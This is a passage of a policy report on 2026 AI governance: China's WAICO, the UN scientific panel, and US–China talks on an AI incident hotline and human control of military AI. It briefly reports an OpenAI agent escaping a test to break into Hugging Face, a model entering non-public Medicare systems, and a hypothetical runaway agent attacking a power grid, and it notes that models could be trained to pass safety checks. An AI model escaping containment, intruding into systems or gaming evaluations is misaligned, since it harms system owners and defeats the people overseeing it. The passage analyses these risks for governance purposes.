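Chinese officials have presented WAICO in much the same way. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026) lists the three priorities they gave it: building AI capacity, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. The two reporters, from the state news agency Xinhua, added that membership would not unnecessarily limit any country's AI development. This will reassure governments that want their own AI industry, but it also means WAICO is unlikely to hold back a dangerous model.

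#### Votes and money

A Council of all the members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and as few as 18 could approve a decision. Magliveras mentions no veto or extra votes for China, but China will still have plenty of influence as host and main supplier of technology.

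He worries more that few countries will ratify. With three members, two would make a quorum, and he warns that one vote could then decide a matter. That could happen only if the other member present abstained, because one vote out of two is less than the required two-thirds. But he is right that such a small organisation would be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

Members will pay annual contributions based on the scale of the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency with ten payment classes and another for the least developed countries. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions and refuse any that would distort WAICO's purposes. It will need to screen them carefully, because a company could otherwise help fund an organisation that introduces its members to suppliers.

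A government wary of joining can ask to attend as an observer, and a member can leave with a year's notice. Joining therefore commits a government to little, which helps explain how China gathered so many signatures in two weeks.

### Xi's speech and the training places

Xi opened WAIC on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing. Li had given the opening speech in the previous two years, so Xi's presence raised the conference's political standing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called WAICO a response to "the call of the Global South". The Global South is a common name for the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

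His specific offers were about access to AI. Caixin Global reported that China would provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League. It would also supply an AI weather-warning system, Mazu, to 30 countries. On safety, Xi promised to improve China's laws, ethical guidelines and standards for using AI so that it stayed safe, reliable and controllable. In the remarks Caixin summarised, he did not propose an international limit on frontier models.

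The training offer is for 1,000 places a year. If China gave all of them to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get an average of about 27. That could substantially help a small country's regulator, but it would not be enough to build an AI industry. The content of the courses will matter more for safety than the number of people who attend. Officials who learn to test models can check the systems their governments buy, including Chinese ones, but courses that teach only installation will mainly help the exporters.

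The other leaders in Shanghai also talked mostly about access and practical uses. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted developing countries to have better access to advanced models and computing power. The prime minister of Thailand, which is not on SESEC's list, wanted to use AI against online fraud and human trafficking.

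In Caixin's account, Guterres made the most specific request on safety. He called for standards on model testing, risk identification and legal liability that countries would mutually recognise. He also praised China's open-source models and said that the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

Guterres came to Shanghai just after the UN had held its own meeting on AI. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly had settled the terms for two new bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China's Action Plan had called for the early launch of both.

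The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The secretary-general recommends them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No country may have more than two members. The assembly approved the first 40 on 12 February 2026, including two from China, Song Haitao and Wang Jian.

Song heads the AI research institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a Shanghai centre that works with the UN's industrial development agency. He has helped write Chinese standards for robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, and has argued for a larger role for developing countries. Wang founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institution that a provincial government set up. *AI Safety in China #26* noted that both men's backgrounds lean towards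 using AI and building capacity, which may affect what they emphasise on the panel.

The two men are less well known for work on AI safety and law than Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan, the Chinese members of the UN's earlier advisory body. But Wang signed a declaration in 2024 urging global cooperation on AI safety, and he has argued that countries should discuss the development of AI within a framework for managing its risks. Neither man is from Tsinghua, so the university has no seat despite its prominence in safety talks.

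The United States objected to the panel as "a significant overreach of the UN mandate and competence", according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Of the two leading AI powers, only China supports the process, so the process may have little effect on the United States, which has the most capable models.

Governments discussed the panel's preliminary findings at the first session of the Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University see the panel and the Dialogue as part of a broader move towards governance centred on the UN. Magliveras is much less impressed, because neither can make binding rules and nobody at the UN is negotiating an AI treaty. The panel could still be useful without legal power. The UN's climate panel cannot bind governments either, but negotiators have relied on its reports for decades.

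### Tsinghua's UN partners and the World Internet Conference

Tsinghua takes part in this work mainly through its AI governance institute, I-AIIG. On 18 July 2026 the institute held a public forum at WAIC with the International AI Governance Association and a hub for ethical and responsible AI that belongs to the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching arm. The China offices of the UN's development and children's agencies and a regional UNESCO office supported the event, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). More than 300 people attended.

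Xue Lan chaired a discussion with officials from two UN agencies and a former president of Mongolia. He cited the Geneva meeting and the panel's first report to argue that the main question was now how to govern AI in practice, rather than whether to govern it. Alexander De Croo, who heads the UN Development Programme, gave the keynote. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation has helped pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, took part in another panel discussion.

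Xue also presented a draft index of AI capacity in 92 countries. His team found that in many of these countries AI was developing faster than its governance, and that countries were unevenly represented in international standards work. His colleague Zhu Xufeng launched a framework for AI agents, with methods for assessing what they can do and classifying the threats they pose. But most of the forum was about development, standards and the practical use of AI. CnAISDA's closed meeting that evening was about frontier risks.

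Tsinghua has a smaller role in a second Chinese effort to support the UN. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual event in the town of Wuzhen, set up an AI safety programme. Zeng Yi leads it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, November 2025) proposed a global system centred on the UN that would prepare for major risks, give all countries equal access to AI and divide responsibilities among governments, companies and researchers.

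Zeng and colleagues supported their case with figures from an incident database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The database relies on news reports, so some of that increase comes from the press paying more attention to AI. They also criticised export controls as zero-sum thinking that makes countries less willing to cooperate on safety, a view close to the Chinese government's.

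The programme attracted Chinese companies that have rarely attended the scientists' dialogues. They could join easily because the text placed no obligations on them. Tencent, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax each had two contributors, Tsinghua had one, and CAICT also took part. Foreign contributors came from universities in Britain, Germany, Russia, Brazil and other countries, but the writing group came from Chinese research institutions and the World Internet Conference. The text is therefore better evidence of what Chinese institutions can agree on than of an international consensus.

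### Wider representation or a rival centre

The first argument for WAICO is that earlier talks left out many countries. Of the 37 countries on SESEC's list, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya had signed the Bletchley Declaration. The other 33 had no say in the first major international text on frontier AI, although their people will use the technology and could suffer from its misuse. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that a few countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

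Members have given similar reasons for joining. Ethiopia's technology ministry described joining as part of the country's commitment to international cooperation on AI, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). A commentary in Asia Times argued that countries used to following AI rules set by others should accept an invitation to help write the rules, even one that serves Beijing's interests. It added that members would want to see results before giving China credit.

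Critics think China is building a rule-making centre that it can control. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, argues this in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. He expects China to use WAICO to spread the idea of cyber sovereignty, under which each state controls its own technology and information with little regard for international human rights law. WAICO could succeed without replacing existing bodies. It could train officials and agree on standards, and members could then promote the same ideas elsewhere.

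Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, in a passage quoted by India's World, also believes China is trying to win support for its "state-centric governance vision". He thinks Washington has made this easier by pulling back from talks on AI and cyber rules and cutting its funding for them.

The agreement gives the critics some support, since one of WAICO's functions is to coordinate rules and technical standards. Some members may care about this more than Chinese officials suggest. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's main functions. Six of those states were among the first signatories. In 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, including China, Russia and Brazil, rejected duplication in global AI governance and said that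 the UN should remain at its centre, but a year later those three countries helped to found a separate organisation.

WAICO's supporters can answer that the UN offers no training programme or supplier network on this scale, and that Guterres himself called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. They can also argue that WAICO's voting rules would let other members outvote China. But a country that depends on Chinese models, training and computing equipment may be reluctant to vote against China.

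Malaysia shows how that dependence can arise without any vote. A Malaysian company runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models, and the national AI platform uses models from Zhipu. Yao Xu and colleagues call this a sovereign system because Malaysians operate and adapt it themselves and keep control of their data. That description is fair, but Malaysia still depends on Chinese suppliers for its next chips and models. The arrangement predates WAICO.

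Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks Chinese norms are most likely to spread this way, through infrastructure and models more than documents. She sees WAICO so far as a way of grouping projects that China was already running with individual countries, and expects it to give Beijing more partners and a reliable group of supporters at the UN. Her view fits the evidence better than the official account or the fear of a rival regulator. WAICO has a long list of members, but by November 2026 it had not come into force or issued a competing standard.

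Governments have not had to choose a side either. China joined a statement in which G20 ministers agreed in September to support innovation and train workers, which are also among WAICO's aims. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, presented the statement as the Trump administration's answer to WAICO.

WAICO could also help with safety, according to CEIAS. Blablová notes that some leading Chinese models are easier to misuse than comparable Western ones, and that stricter testing under WAICO would benefit everyone who uses them. As customers, WAICO's members are well placed to ask for this testing. CAICT already tests Chinese models but usually withholds their names. If governments such as Indonesia's and Brazil's refused to buy a model without seeing its test results, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to publish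 them.

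## 2026: The US and Chinese governments resume talks on AI

While China was signing up members for WAICO, it was arranging direct talks with the United States. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 that their governments should discuss AI. By the end of September they had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The announcements left most of the practical details open, including which incidents would call for a warning.

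### From Beijing in May to New York in September

Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the visit as producing "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

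New models had made the subject harder to dismiss than it had been at the Geneva talks in 2024. Singer (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that by May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security weaknesses that experts had missed for decades. Officials could worry about who would get such a tool next even if they had no view on superintelligence.

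People on each side said that the other had agreed to talks out of weakness, which made the talks easier to defend at home. Bessent said in May that the Chinese were willing to have a good discussion "because we are in the lead". In July, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage, according to Asia Times (2026).

The May summit created a Board of Trade to handle tariff cuts, but CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* judged that the new boards left AI, advanced chips and military technology "outside the room". DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the visit, called the promise of the new channels uncertain. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report of 21 July that the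 AI talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Asia Times expected the talks to cover the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property.

The second subject was already contentious. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, a dispute grew in Washington over whether Chinese companies had "distilled" American models, which means training a model on another model's answers. Xiao recounts that Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies and that China's commerce ministry accused the Americans of double standards. Bessent then led the American side in the AI talks, and the commerce ministry reported on them for China.

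He Lifeng and Bessent held the first AI session in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. They discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. Bessent hoped for protocols on the main risks, such as runaway agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong outlet now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

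Bessent also discussed a recent American failure, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into systems at the model host Hugging Face. He blamed OpenAI's management and said that laboratories were free to slow down at any time. In doing so, he accepted that a dangerous incident could start in the United States, which was useful for the talks.

On 24 September the Chinese commerce ministry said that follow-up work would also go through the trade consultations, Global Times reported.

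### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The governments announced the AI agreement in separate statements, which ABC News compared in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese statement was one page long and "light on details". The table draws on that comparison, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and quotations from the White House fact sheet in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

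| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Warnings | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |

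The two versions differ only in what they call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had chosen to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government continued to call it AI. In November Xinhua's English service used "super intelligence" when it reported Trump's words and "artificial intelligence" when it reported Xi's.

The difference could matter if anyone reads the American text literally. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while Trump uses it for AI in general. If an ordinary AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, that would clearly be an AI incident, but an official who wanted to keep quiet could say that it did not involve superintelligence.

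Both governments also wrote of the "next" meeting, so they apparently counted the session in New York as the first.

The governments disagreed more seriously about where the dialogue might lead. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reported. Two days after the agreement, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether accepting bilateral talks meant China had moved towards the American model. He replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

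Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. These positions are compatible as long as the system only carries warnings, but they would conflict if Chinese negotiators asked for rules on what developers may release.

### What the incident channel would do

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent that searches for security flaws. The agent escapes its test environment and starts breaking into other computers, including some at an American power company. The power company's security staff see an attack on the electricity grid from servers in China. They have to advise Washington within hours, but they cannot tell from the traffic whether the Chinese military or a runaway program is behind it.

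If the channel worked, the developer would report the agent's escape to a Chinese regulator, and a Chinese official would send the Americans a short message. The message would give the time of the escape, the addresses the agent was using, what it was trying to do and how to block it. American defenders could compare those details with their own records. If they matched, the White House would have a good reason to hold off on retaliating while the two sides shut the agent down.

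This could help even if the Americans had little trust in China, because they could check most of the message themselves. But a message that matched their findings would not prove that the attack was an accident, since a government could attack on purpose and then report a runaway agent as cover.

#### What would trigger an alert

In this example, Chinese officials might have to send a warning when the agent escapes, when it enters an American network or only when it does damage. The earliest warning would be the most useful but also the most embarrassing. According to Stan, the Americans proposed in New York that the system cover incidents that amount to national security threats. A narrow reading of that proposal could exclude the escape itself, even though defenders would still have time to prepare at that point.

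*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article in which Christopher LaRoche argued that the two countries still lack shared criteria for notifying each other. He worried that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The comparison describes the channel's purpose better than how it would work in practice. Governments control their own nuclear missiles and normally know about any launch, but an AI incident may begin inside a private company that does not notice for days, or that notices and hopes to fix the problem before anyone finds out.

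Reports of AI incidents can be slow to arrive even between friendly countries. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to the technology publication Information Age. A hotline between governments would still depend on companies reporting such incidents promptly.

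#### Who would send it and what would follow

Neither government has said who will staff the channel. The Cyberspace Administration would be a natural place for a Chinese developer to report an escaped agent. But the foreign ministry usually speaks to foreign governments, and a vice-premier responsible for trade negotiated the channel. If a report has to pass through all three, it could reach the Americans after they have made up their minds.

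It is also unclear what a government must do after it receives an alert. The Chinese company in the example would want to know whether reporting would put it on the US Entity List. American officials would want the right to ask questions and see evidence. Without some protection for those who report, a developer has a strong incentive to say as little as possible.

*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, gave the most detailed description of what Beijing wanted to settle. It quoted a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been short and that the two sides planned to work on specific problems in November. The first was how to grade risks, including what counts as a "major" risk or a serious loss of control. The second was which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a side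 that failed to report.

That last item would make using the channel mandatory rather than a courtesy, which goes well beyond anything the White House has announced. The third item was to place AI in a wider framework that gives more countries a voice, a direction Kratsios had ruled out.

### The Shenzhen meeting and the November session

Bessent described the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither subject.

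Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. The meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan, so there was little time to discuss model testing. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump listed "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. Both remarks come from Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

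#### Humans in military decisions

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip.

If the Chinese government confirms it, the understanding would be much broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also be vaguer, since in the same interview Bessent applied the principle to "any" military decision, then to "major military actions", and then to launching a "major military operation". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the last might not. Being "involved" in a decision is also a weaker standard than controlling it.

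Xinhua's account does not mention a military agreement. Bessent may have had in mind Xi's sentence about human control, which is general enough to include weapons but is not a promise by the armed forces. The Reuters report that AsiaOne carried also refers to "other safeguards" without naming any. Neither government has published a text, so the evidence for the understanding is the US Treasury secretary's statement.

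Military contacts have developed separately from the AI talks. In September the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, ABC News reported. In the power company example, American commanders would probably also want to use the military channel, but nobody has explained how it would connect to the AI channel.

#### No sign of a separate session

There is no public record of a separate AI session in November. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for one. A week later, after the presidents had met, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin that the next dialogue was planned for November.

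The governments may have counted meetings in Shenzhen as the session. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet there to discuss AI risks and the hotline, and he said in his speech that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue. Officials may also have met without announcing it. In either case, nothing public shows that they settled the questions about grading and reporting that the Chinese negotiator had described.

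#### New chip restrictions

Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures cover chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence. He also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

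China had taken a similar step in October, when it proposed export controls on its own AI technology. Neither government treated the dialogue as a reason to hold back on such controls. In Geneva, export controls had displaced the discussion of risk. This time the talks continued despite them, possibly because the presidents had a trade truce to protect and planned to meet four times in a year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) cites George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, as saying that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips, and that both sides might start with something easy to build trust.

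### What Chinese scholars contributed

Chinese scholars had argued for official talks well before September. In April 2026 Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences took part in Senator Bernie Sanders's event on Capitol Hill about existential risk from AI. There, American politicians and journalists could hear Chinese experts express fears that many Americans share. This weakens the argument, common in Washington, that American caution is pointless because nobody in China is worried.

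The event came weeks before Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks, but there is no evidence that it influenced their decision. Sanders sits with the Democrats and had no part in the administration's negotiations. The event was also about human extinction, while the September agreement dealt with incidents and an exchange of views.

Xiao, of Tsinghua's CISS, made the most practical proposals. She published them on 3 September, less than three weeks before the session in New York, and borrowed her three categories from the International AI Safety Report:

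- **Misuse by non-state actors.** The governments would name types of infrastructure that deserve protection and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. They would also work together against AI-enabled fraud and make their systems for labelling AI-generated content compatible.
- **Malfunctions of frontier systems.** A joint technical group would meet regularly to discuss test methods, incident reports and responsible release.
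- **Effects on society.** The two sides would compare ways to protect children and help workers, which Xiao thought the least sensitive subject and so an easy place to show goodwill.

Xiao also wanted each country to name emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. She considered this more realistic than building a full crisis mechanism at once. She was worried about the kind of accident described above, in which a government has little time to tell a technical failure from an attack.

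The incident channel resembles Xiao's proposal, but that does not show that it came from her, because the American side proposed an alert system in New York and the idea of a hotline is decades old. Xiao also complained that Beijing had not published a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion. Her complaint, a rare public criticism of the Chinese government from someone at CISS, suggests that her centre was not writing the agenda.

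There is better evidence that officials and state media were listening to people like her. Yuyuan Tantian said it had spoken to leading participants in unofficial US–China talks before describing the November agenda. Officials, local authorities and think tanks also discussed AI with American visitors at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing on 25 August, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Ideas can reach government through such contacts, but no Chinese or American official has publicly attributed any part of the September agreement to a scholar.

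Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but the American chip measures came three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

### Arguments for and against the talks

The case for talks is strongest where both countries face the same attackers. A criminal group could use a downloadable model to attack hospitals in Shanghai as easily as in Chicago, and each government may see warning signs that the other needs. The two governments could share these signs without slowing their own AI developers. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could get in the way.

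Talks can also prevent a mistake from becoming a confrontation. Even a Chinese leader who thought AI was unlikely to escape human control would want Washington to believe him if he said that a Chinese AI agent had attacked an American network by accident.

So far, the talks have not limited what anyone may build, so they have not confirmed the old suspicions that China wants to gain time and the United States wants to freeze its lead. They seem more likely to delay domestic rules for developers, because ministers can point to the dialogue as proof that they are dealing with the problem.

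Abiri raises a related objection in his Caixin commentary, that an alert goes out only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to move on to requirements developers must meet before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's agenda includes exchanging testing practices, which is a step in that direction. But comparing methods is much easier than agreeing to keep models that fail the tests off the market, and Trump's reluctance to add guardrails makes such an agreement unlikely for now.

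Leaks are a danger in talks about testing. Someone who knows exactly how a laboratory checks for biological knowledge could train a model to pass the check, and a detailed account of how a model attacked a network could help others copy the attack. The governments could keep sensitive questions and results secret, as Canada's institute has advised evaluators to do, but then neither could confirm the other's scores.

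The military understanding is harder to verify than the incident channel. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems to see whether a person approves each major operation. A government that receives a warning about a runaway agent can check it against network records, but one that receives no warning cannot know whether nothing happened or the other side hid an incident.

### What it means to put trade officials in charge

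The trade officials in the AI talks were senior and met regularly. He Lifeng can deal with several ministries at once, which the diplomats in Geneva could not do. The trade teams were already in their eighth round of consultations, so the two governments could discuss AI without arranging a separate meeting.

Neither leader has much technical support of his own. CAISI, the American testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department, not Bessent's Treasury, and the Chinese specialists who could explain an escaped agent work at places such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Lab, or for the developers. Xiao uses the term "expertise-authority gap" for this separation between the companies and universities that have most of the knowledge and the governments that have the power to act on it. Her proposed joint technical group would be one way to close the gap, but neither government had announced such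 a group by early December.

Trade negotiators are also used to exchanging one concession for another. That could help, because Beijing most wants to discuss chips and sanctions on companies, but it could also let a dispute over something unrelated, such as soybeans, hold up a safety measure. A warning channel is useful only if both sides keep it open when relations are bad, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
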